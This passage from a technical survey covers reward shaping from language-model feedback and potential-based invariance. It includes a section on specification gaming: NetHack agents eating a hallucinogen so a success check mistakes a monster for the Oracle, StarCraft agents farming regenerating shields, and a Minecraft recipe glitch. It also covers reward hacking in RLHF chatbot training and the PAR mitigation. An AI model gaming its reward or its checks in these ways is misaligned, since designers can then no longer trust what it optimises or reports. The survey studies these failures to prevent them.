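Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, also learn a score for each state from a language model's comparisons, but they use it without a base reward. The model sees descriptions of two consecutive states and judges which is closer to the goal. A network learns a score σ from these rankings, and the agent trains on the reward

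r = σ(s′) − σ(s)

usually with a small penalty for each step. The main purpose of taking the difference is to limit the damage from unreliable rankings. If the model ranks s′ above s in a share p of repeated queries, the best fit for that pair on its own is

σ(s′) − σ(s) = ln(p / (1 − p))

This is 2.2 at p = 0.9, 0.4 at p = 0.6 and 0 at p = 0.5. When the model's answers are split evenly, the reward for that step is therefore zero, which is better than a random reward. But the method detects only inconsistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time produces a large reward in the wrong direction.

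Lin and colleagues tested four language models on grid worlds with keys and locked doors. On the task with one door, GPT-4 ranked 98% of the pairs correctly, Llama-3 70B 89%, Mixtral 65% and Llama-3 8B 54%. Agents trained on score differences from the two better models learned faster than agents trained on the scores themselves or on the sparse task reward. With one query per pair, the two weaker models' rankings weren't good enough for agents to learn either task with locked doors.

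Repeated queries helped in a simulation with 60% accuracy, where agents' returns rose from about 0 with one query per pair to nearly the maximum with ten. The simulated errors were independent, so they tended to cancel. Ten such answers favor the correct state 63% of the time, favor the wrong one 17% of the time, and tie otherwise. A real model's errors are probably less independent, but five queries to Mixtral still gave faster learning and higher returns than one in all four tasks where Lin and colleagues compared them.

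They call σ a potential function, but Müller and Kudenko correctly object that the method departs from potential-based shaping and can therefore lead to suboptimal policies. The reward leaves out the discount factor, the final state keeps its score, and there is no base reward whose optimal policies the method could preserve. The method works because of these departures, since a truly potential-based reward on its own would make all policies equally good.

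Rearranging the discounted sum shows what the agent actually maximizes:

return = −σ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[σ(s₁) + γσ(s₂) + γ²σ(s₃) + …]

where the score of the final state repeats forever. This is the return from using the scores directly as rewards, multiplied by a constant, except that an agent that ends the episode keeps receiving the score of the state where it ended.

That exception is an advantage over direct scores. Suppose the goal has a score of 3 and the state next to it has a score of 2. If the scores are the reward, finishing gives 3 and ends the episode, while waiting next to the goal forever gives a discounted total of 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200. With score differences, finishing gives 1 and waiting gives 0. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the differences, so the designer doesn't have to choose a zero point.

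But if the network gives its highest score to a state that is not the goal, the best policy is still to go there and stay. This may be why Lin and colleagues found a step penalty essential to prevent reward hacking with both direct scores and score differences, though score differences were less sensitive to the penalty's size. Direct scores worked better on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where the weaker models seemed to favor moving faster over simply moving forward.

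*A Reward Analysis of Reinforcement Learning from Large Language Model Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, tested whether rescaling the rewards helps. None of the methods tended to beat the original differences. One method replaced each difference with a fixed positive or negative reward according to its sign, so the rewards around a loop no longer always cancel. An agent that returns to its starting score through two small gains and one large loss earns two positive rewards and only one negative one, and it could repeat this indefinitely.

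A designer could also get the guarantee by keeping the score network and adding γσ(s′) − σ(s) to a sparse base reward, with σ set to 0 at the end of each episode. VLM-PBRS does essentially this.

### Potentials for several agents

When several agents work as a team, a single potential for the whole team hides who contributed. If one agent makes progress while another undoes something, it is unclear whether the new state is better. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, therefore have the language model rank each step separately from each agent's point of view. The prompt tells the model to assume that the teammate will act as well as possible, so that an agent doesn't wait for its teammate to commit to something first. Each agent i then trains on the difference in its own score:

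rᵢ = σᵢ(s′) − σᵢ(s)

The one exception is that an agent that stays still receives 0. This breaks the cancellation in teams, because a teammate can change an agent's score while the agent stands still. Suppose a teammate's action lowers a waiting agent's score from 2 to 1. The agent loses nothing, and if it then moves and restores the score to 2, it earns 1. If the two agents can repeat this, they can keep collecting reward, as the bicycle did by riding in circles. Removing the exception would make every reward a difference in scores again, but an agent would then gain or lose reward through its teammate's actions.

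*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (Lin, 2025) describes the experiments, each run with three seeds. In one task, two agents have to press two switches to open a door. In another, one agent clears rubble so that the other can reach injured people. With rankings from GPT-4o, agents learned both tasks faster than with a shared team reward or hand-written individual rewards. Rankings from Llama-3.1 8B were good enough for the rubble task but not for the switches.

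On the rubble task, GPT-4o's rankings also worked slightly better than a hand-written ranking rule. The rule always required one agent to start with the rubble that blocked the way, but during training the agent sometimes passed other rubble that would have been quicker to remove immediately than to come back for.

A proper potential-based term also has a guarantee for teams, but a weaker one. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) cites Devlin and Kudenko as showing that it preserves the *Nash equilibria*, the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Each agent can have a different potential, because an agent's shaping term lowers all its returns from the starting state by the same amount. But a team can have bad equilibria. If two people have to lift a table together, neither gains by trying alone,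 so both doing nothing is an equilibrium. Shaping preserves that equilibrium too, and it can affect which equilibrium the agents learn.

Urgun and Gungor have a language model write a reward program, rather than a potential, for each agent in a cooking game. The system limits the size of the program's output at each step, adds it to the shared base reward, and selects programs by the base return alone. In the four kitchens they tested, the selected rewards led to more deliveries than the game's default reward. The per-step limit doesn't cap the total bonus, however, so a program that passes the checks can still give agents more reward for collecting endlessly than for cooking. The selection rejects such a program only if the trained agents discover the exploit.

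### Converting an existing reward

A designer who already has a generated reward function doesn't need to ask the model for a potential. The potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) of Forbes and colleagues converts almost any added reward into a form that preserves the optimal policies. The agent receives the added rewards F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on as usual until the last step. If the episode has N steps, the added reward on the last one is

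F′ = −(F₀/γ^(N−1) + F₁/γ^(N−2) + … + F_(N−2)/γ)

Dividing by powers of γ offsets the discounting between each reward and the end of the episode. After discounting, the deduction exactly cancels the added rewards the agent has already collected, so every episode's added rewards total 0. The code only needs to keep a running sum, and it works even if nobody understands the reward function.

The deduction can be very large. Suppose the function that gave 0.02 per forward step rewarded an agent on every step of a 640-step episode. At γ = 0.99, those rewards have a discounted total of just under 2 at the start, but the deduction on the last step would be about 1,229. A learning algorithm has to connect that single penalty with the hundreds of small rewards before it.

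Forbes and colleagues see some benefit in the delay, because the agent can follow the added rewards for a while before it learns that they are worthless in the long run. But they warn that the agent may temporarily learn to regard states near the end of an episode as bad, which is the opposite of what a designer wants when the goal is at the end. One remedy is to subtract the average added reward at each step, so that the final deduction averages zero.

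Their more general method, generalized reward matching, can take back each reward sooner. With a delay of 20 steps, a bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key would lead to a deduction of about 0.24, and any remaining deductions would come on the last step. The designer can choose any schedule that takes back every reward exactly once and never before the agent has received it. If the program takes back each reward on the same step, the added reward is always 0 and has no effect. The designer therefore has to choose a delay long enough for the reward to guide the agent but short enough for the agent to learn from the deduction.

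Forbes and colleagues tested these conversions on exploration bonuses, not on code from a language model. For generated code, a potential that measures progress is probably easier to learn from, because the agent loses reward when it actually loses progress.

### Why a valid potential may not help

Even a correctly built potential can be useless or slow learning down. In their earlier paper, Müller and Kudenko derive conditions for a helpful potential from the first update that Q-learning makes. If all value estimates start at Q₀, the first update for an ordinary step raises the estimate for an action only if

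r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀

where r is the base reward. A good potential should meet this condition for steps that make progress and fail it for all others. The learner then repeats progress as soon as it has stumbled on it.

**Scale.** Suppose Q₀ is 0 and the only base reward is 1 at the goal. The last step earns 1 − Φ(s), which should be positive, and ending the episode anywhere else earns −Φ(s), which should be negative. The potential should therefore stay between 0 and 1. With the 0-to-10 progress scores from the earlier example, the last step earns −9, while each step of waiting next to the goal earns only −0.1. Finishing is still optimal, but the agent may take a long time to learn this because its first success brings a large negative reward.

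**Small steps.** A potential that rises gradually has a problem that scaling can't fix. An improvement of δ earns a positive shaping reward only if

δ > Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ

At γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.8, the potential must rise by more than about 0.008 for the shaping reward to be positive. An agent that improves its potential from 0.800 to 0.805 earns −0.003, so the learner's first update discourages a step in the right direction. If a robot's potential rises evenly from 0 to 0.9 over 500 steps, every step after the potential passes about 0.18 has a negative shaping reward. The paper says the problem is greater at low potentials, but its inequality implies the opposite. With negative potentials, small retreats earn a positive reward. A potential that rises in a few distinct jumps, such as 0.2 for the key and 0.5 for the open door, avoids most of these errors.

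**Offset.** Adding a constant to the potential of every nonterminal state keeps the model's ranking of those states but changes the shaping rewards. If each step carries a penalty of 0.01, a step with a shaping reward of 0.005 still has a negative total reward. Lowering all nonterminal potentials by 1 cancels the penalty, because it adds 0.01 to every ordinary step at γ = 0.99. But the terminal potential has to stay at 0, so the last step earns an extra 1 wherever the episode ends. In LavaGap, stepping into the lava would also earn this extra reward, and an untrained agent might learn to do that first. Müller and Kudenko therefore expect the method to be less useful when the difference between endings matters or when episodes are short.

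The offset may also help explain why wrong labels did better than no labels in the VLM-PBRS experiment. Before the preference network has learned anything, it gives every image a similar score, so the potential is probably around 0.45 everywhere. In tabular Q-learning, a constant potential of 0.45 is equivalent to raising every starting estimate by 0.45. The estimates for actions the agent has tried without success then fall below those for untried actions, which encourages it to explore. The agents in the experiment used neural networks and a different algorithm, so the equivalence is only approximate. Training on the sparse reward plus a constant potential of 0.45 would show how much of the improvement comes from the offset rather than the labels.

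## What invariance does and does not do about specification gaming

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a team of agents fights an enemy army. The designers added a dense reward for reducing the enemy's health or shields, but some units' shields grow back. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents learned to spare these units, wait for their shields to recover and damage them again.

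With a potential-based term, the agents would gain nothing from this cycle. If the potential is minus the enemy's remaining health and shields, the agents lose reward whenever the shields recover, and damaging them again only wins back what was lost. Forbes and colleagues argue more generally that if an added term leaves the optimal policies unchanged, an agent that has converged to an optimal policy cannot be "hacking" it. Müller and Kudenko go further and call VLM-PBRS inherently resilient against reward hacking. In their tests, it did at least as well as using the same scores directly.

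The argument depends on three assumptions that can each be false: the base reward matches what the designer wants, the added term is there only to help the agent learn, and training gets close to an optimal policy.

### The agent that hallucinated the Oracle

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) trained agents to play NetHack, a game where the player explores a randomly generated dungeon full of monsters. The game describes events in short text messages. The language model Llama 2 compared pairs of these messages, drawn from a set of 500,000 pairs, and chose the message that suggested better play. A reward model trained on these choices then gave the agent extra reward for messages such as "The door opens."

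In one task, the agent has to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in one branch of the dungeon. The base reward is 50 for standing near the Oracle and 0 otherwise. Agents trained on this reward alone made no progress. With Motif's reward added, they succeeded in about 30% of episodes (Dharna and colleagues give 40%), yet they almost never left the first level. They had learned to do the following:

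1. Survive for thousands of turns until a yellow mold appears, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse. While the agent hallucinates, other monsters look like random creatures from elsewhere in the game.
3. Find another monster and stay near it without attacking, even if it attacks.
4. Wait until the monster looks like the Oracle. The program that checks for success looks only at appearances, so it declares the task complete.

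Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards which lead to acceptable behavior separately can lead to bad behavior together. The name partly fits, because Motif's reward taught the agent to fight and survive, which it needed for the exploit. But the name is misleading about the base reward, which was flawed on its own. Agents trained only on the base reward behaved acceptably because they never managed to collect it.

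The sizes of the rewards also suggest that the agent had little reason to hallucinate except to collect the base reward. In the listed settings, one success is worth 5,000 times as much as the first appearance of a message that scores one standard deviation above average.

A potential-based version of Motif's reward would not have removed that reason. A hallucinated Oracle earns the same base reward as the real one, so the better strategy is whichever is quicker and more likely to succeed. Adding a potential-based term doesn't change which strategy is better. Even if descending is better, an agent that has already learned to hallucinate may never discover this. A potential-based version might also have taught the agent too little to find either solution.

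When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without changing their meaning much, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the Oracle. The base reward was the same for both prompts, so an apparently minor change in the generated reward determined which solution the agent learned. If the generated rewards had been potential-based, both prompts would have led to the same optimal policies, but the trained agents could still have behaved differently.

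The reliable fix was to change the base reward. Klissarov and colleagues created a version of the task, "oracle-sober", that counts a success only if the agent isn't hallucinating. Motif still solved this version, though less often.

Motif's own reward also caused a failure that invariance does address. The agent's reward for a message is normally divided by the cube of the number of times the message has appeared in the episode, so repeating a message forever earns only about 1.2 times the first reward (1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …). When the researchers removed this division in a task based on the game's score, the agent got stuck in endless loops, trying to use armor and weapons that its controls didn't let it use. A potential-based term would also have made those loops worthless.

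The best argument for invariance is that it leaves a designer fewer places to look for faults. With a potential-based term, an exploit can be optimal only if it is already optimal under the base reward, which is usually short. For example, adding one condition fixed the Oracle task.

This works less well when agents can't learn from any simple base reward. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2021 NetHack competition in which many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters, because the score rewards kills. The game's goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back. A designer could make that the base reward and turn the score into a potential. But agents almost never achieve the goal, and all policies that never achieve it have the same shaped return, so the agent would have no lasting reason to prefer any of them.

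### Better search finds more exploits

Earlier algorithms had not found the hallucination exploit. Klissarov and colleagues found that agents completed the Oracle task much more consistently with the largest version of Llama 2 than with smaller ones, so a better source of rewards made the flaw in the task more damaging. Dharna and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume an environment is free of exploits just because previous methods found none.

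A good potential has the same effect, because it helps the agent maximize the base reward even where that reward is flawed. But a better algorithm or more training would do the same, and the flaw exists whether or not an agent finds it. If the agent finds it in a simulator, the designer has a chance to fix it before the agent's actions have real consequences.

More competence can also end an exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe an OpenAI Minecraft agent that learned to imitate people from videos and then trained on rewards for obtaining items. A glitch in the game's recipe book can make an item appear in the inventory without the player crafting it. The agent used the glitch to collect the reward for a crafting table, but then had no real table on which to make a pickaxe.

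An agent that had practiced imitating the first few minutes of human games didn't get stuck using the glitch. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once an agent can reach more valuable items often enough, it abandons the glitch, because using it means giving up more reward later. The glitch was therefore a poor strategy even under the flawed reward, and shaping that guides an agent past it would help. The hallucination, however, may have been the best strategy available, in which case better shaping only makes the agent more likely to find it.

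### Corrections that invariance would cancel

Some added terms are supposed to change the optimal policy. In Osei's cleaning task, hiding the four patches of dirt under a rug scored 24.0 on the base reward, and delivering them to the bin scored 23.9. Suppose a language model adds a term to correct this, subtracting 2 for each covered patch. Hiding then scores 16.0, well below delivering. Any penalty above 0.025 per patch would make delivering score higher than hiding.

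If the system forces the penalty into potential-based form, the penalty no longer corrects the behavior. The potential falls by 2 for each covered patch and returns to 0 at the end of the episode, which gives the robot back the 8 points it lost. Without discounting, hiding scores 24.0 again, so the guarantee holds but preserves the wrong behavior.

In NetHack, for example, the player starts with a pet, and killing it increases the score. Klissarov and colleagues report that agents trained on the score killed the pet 99.4% of the time. Agents trained with Motif's reward killed it 33.4% of the time, with large variation between runs, and still achieved a higher score. Most players would consider this an improvement, but a reward guaranteed to preserve the score's optimal policies could not make a lasting correction of this kind.

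A designer can avoid the problem by putting corrections in the base reward and hints about progress in the potential. Invariance then helps with safety, because in the long run a potential-based term cannot outweigh a penalty in the base reward, whereas an ordinary bonus could. But someone has to decide which terms are corrections. A language model that writes a single reward function usually mixes corrections with hints, and a program that converts the whole function into potential-based form cancels both.

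A correction to the base reward needs a different kind of guarantee, one that allows the optimal policy to change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the optimal policy under its repaired reward does at least as well, by the true reward, as a chosen reference policy, but not that it does better.

### Training stops before the optimum

The invariance guarantee for potential-based terms can matter in practice even though agents rarely reach an optimal policy. These terms preserve the ranking of all policies, so any change of policy that raises the expected shaped return also raises the expected base return, however bad the two policies are.

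However, the learning algorithm has to estimate the expected returns from a limited number of steps. An agent can receive a shaping reward for entering a state with a high potential long before its estimates account for losing that reward later. *PhysEDA* (2026), which uses potential-based shaping to train agents for chip design, warns that a strong shaping term can dominate the early stages of training and steer the agent toward states that have a high potential but don't score well in the simulator. *PhysEDA* therefore reduces the term's weight from 1 to 0 over the course of training.

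If a term preserves only the optimal policies and not the ranking of the others, stopping early causes a more serious problem. Two rewards are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that if the agent can choose its actions at random with any probabilities, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

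The proof is simplest for an agent that can choose randomly between two policies at the start of each episode. Suppose two rewards have the same best and worst policies, and we rescale both so that the worst policy returns 0 and the best returns 1. Some third policy returns 0.3 under the first reward and 0.5 under the second. An agent that follows the best policy in 40% of episodes and the worst in the rest gets 0.4 under both. Switching from the third policy to this mixture raises the first return and lowers the second, so the rewards are hackable. The rewards are unhackable only if every policy has the same rescaled return under both.

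Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that choose at random at every step, and for the set of policies within a small distance of the optimum. Training an agent until it is nearly optimal therefore doesn't avoid the problem. A later paper, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), derives the theorem as a special case of a more general result.

An added shaping term is therefore safe in this strict sense only if it preserves the whole ranking of policies (or makes all policies equal, which is useless). Apart from rescaling and redistribution, only potential-based terms preserve the ranking. The theorem also applies to the base reward as a statement of the designer's intention. If the base reward ranks any policies differently from what the designer wants, it is hackable, and adding a potential-based term leaves exactly the same pairs of policies in the wrong order.

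Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies can help. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, but whose reward covers only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on this reward but lower on the true one. If it can also act at random, the two rewards can rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both rewards, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 on the robot's reward and 1.5 on the true one.

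Skalse and colleagues claimed that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite list of policies that don't all behave the same. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this slightly by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on a single line.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts tiny differences and policies that no agent would ever find in training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if optimizing the proxy gives a lower true return than some base policy, such as typical human driving. The one-time bonus for the key in DoorKey is hackable by the strict definition but not by the looser one, because the best policy with the bonus still reaches the goal every time.

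### Shaping terms that fade out

PIES, Behboudian and colleagues' fading method, gives the shaping term a weight that starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. With C = 1,000, the agent trains on the base reward alone after 1,000 episodes. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) reports that PIES speeds up learning when the advice is good and converges to the original optimal policy however bad the advice is.

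In *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the agent learns separate value estimates for the base reward and the advice, and chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of the two. As the weight on the advice falls to 0, the agent's choice comes to depend only on the base estimates.

Unlike potential-based shaping, reducing the weight to 0 works with any added term, including one that nobody understands. But the guarantee applies only in the limit, after the term is gone. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that the weight should reach 0 early enough for the agent to recover if it has been exploiting the term. Suppose a designer gives a bonus of 0.02 for every step at γ = 0.99, in a task with a reward of 1 at the goal. The bonus stops changing the optimal policy once its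 weight falls to about one half. An agent that has spent the first half of the schedule avoiding the goal then has to discover it with little help.

The right speed depends on how good the advice is, which the designer may not know. A fixed schedule wastes training on bad advice and may remove good advice too soon. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) compared schedules for auxiliary rewards when training language models to answer questions using retrieved documents. Linear fading did worst, with accuracy 2.35 points lower on average, apparently because the rewards faded too early.

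*Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) shows that until a bonus of at most b per step fades, it changes any policy's return by at most b/(1 − γ). After the bonus reaches 0, each policy's return equals its true return, but the agent still has the behavior it learned earlier. In the paper's test, a constant bonus did about as well as a fading one, but the test used only one seed.

Fading would not have repaired the Oracle task either. Once the generated reward was gone, the agent would still have known how to hallucinate, and the base reward would still have rewarded it for doing so.

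### Invariance for the whole learning process

An agent's behavior while it learns can matter as much as its final policy. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) therefore treats learning itself as a decision problem. The state includes the agent's present situation and everything it has experienced so far, and a "policy" is a complete learning algorithm. The algorithm's return includes all the rewards the agent collects while it explores.

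The potential can then depend on the whole history, so it can measure how much the agent has learned. Lidayan and colleagues prove that adding γΦ(new history) − Φ(old history) never changes which learning algorithm is best on average over a range of tasks. They also prove that any other kind of added term changes which algorithm is best in some case.

This guarantee is useful for *meta-learning*, in which one algorithm trains another to learn well. Lidayan and colleagues tested it with agents that had ten attempts to choose between two levers, without knowing which one paid 90% of the time and which paid 10%. Without shaping, the agents tried both levers too often at first. The researchers then used the number of times an agent had pulled whichever lever paid first as a potential. The agents improved faster and still reached the optimal strategy.

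When the same number served directly as a reward, the agents never reached the optimal strategy. They kept pulling the first lever that had produced a success, whatever happened afterwards. An agent that picks at random until its first success would settle on the bad lever 10% of the time.

An ordinary agent needs a different guarantee, because its designer usually cares about the final policy on one task. Lidayan and colleagues therefore require a potential that has an upper limit and never falls during training, such as the farthest distance the agent has ever reached. They don't reset it to 0 after each episode, because what the agent has learned remains useful. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, so the advantage a policy can gain by raising it shrinks toward 0. The optimal policy under the shaped reward then becomes arbitrarily close to optimal under the base reward,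 but the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes.

If γ is below 1 and episodes can end early, a potential that has settled at a value c can still affect behavior, because it subtracts (1 − γ)c from the reward at each further step. This is harmless if only success ends an episode early, but in LavaGap it would be one more reason to step into the lava. Subtracting c from the potential, so that it settles at 0, would remove the penalty.

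Lidayan and colleagues tested the idea on Mountain Car, where the car starts in a valley and has to climb the opposite slope first to build up speed. Each step costs 1, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. They trained agents with PPO, using ten seeds for each version of the added reward:

| Added reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Current distance from the bottom of the valley | Agents climbed higher early on, but later avoided the goal to keep collecting |
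| The same distance as an ordinary potential | Preserved the optimum but didn't help learning |
| Farthest distance so far in training, smoothed, as a potential | Agents reached the goal sooner and didn't exploit the reward |

The ordinary potential may have failed because the car has to roll back down to gain speed and loses reward each time it does. The farthest distance the car has reached so far doesn't fall when it rolls back. The last two versions were both safe, so the improvement came from choosing a better measure of progress.

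### Bounded rewards in training from human feedback

When people train chatbots from human feedback, a reward model scores complete responses. There is usually no separate base reward to preserve, and the reward model is an imperfect proxy for what people want. If training pushes the score too high, the responses can become repetitive or far too long. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits how much the chatbot can gain from very high scores.

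Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts the score of a reference response from the score of the new one and applies the sigmoid function:

reward = sigmoid(score − reference score)

Raising the score from 0 to 1 above the reference increases the reward from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.01. Training also penalizes drift from the starting model, so beyond a certain point a higher score adds less reward than the extra drift takes away.

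PAR does not preserve the ranking of policies. Suppose one policy always scores 1 above the reference, while another scores 5 above it half the time and 1 below it the other half. The second has the higher average score (2 against 1), but the first has the higher average reward under PAR (0.73 against 0.63). Fu and colleagues intend this change because they don't trust very high scores.

The theorem for PAR only limits the variance of the return, which is at most 1/(1 − γ)² if every reward has an absolute value below 1. At the paper's setting of γ = 0.999, that limit is a million, and it applies to any other reward bounded in the same way. The theorem does not show whether the responses are good, so the case for PAR depends on experiments.

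In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained the small language model Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the data. Another language model then compared its responses with those of the starting model, with an adjustment for length:

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Unmodified score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
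| Average of five reward models | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping also limits the reward, yet it failed completely, so a limit alone is not enough. Simple rescaling did almost as well as PAR.

These figures come from the end of training, when training on the unmodified score had already made the model worse. PAR did little to improve the best model at any point during training. Its main benefit was keeping the model good for longer, which makes it easier to stop training at the right time. In a second experiment, training on the unmodified score didn't collapse for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B, and PAR helped less there. PAR's effect was also smaller with GRPO, an algorithm that doesn't use a separate network to estimate returns.
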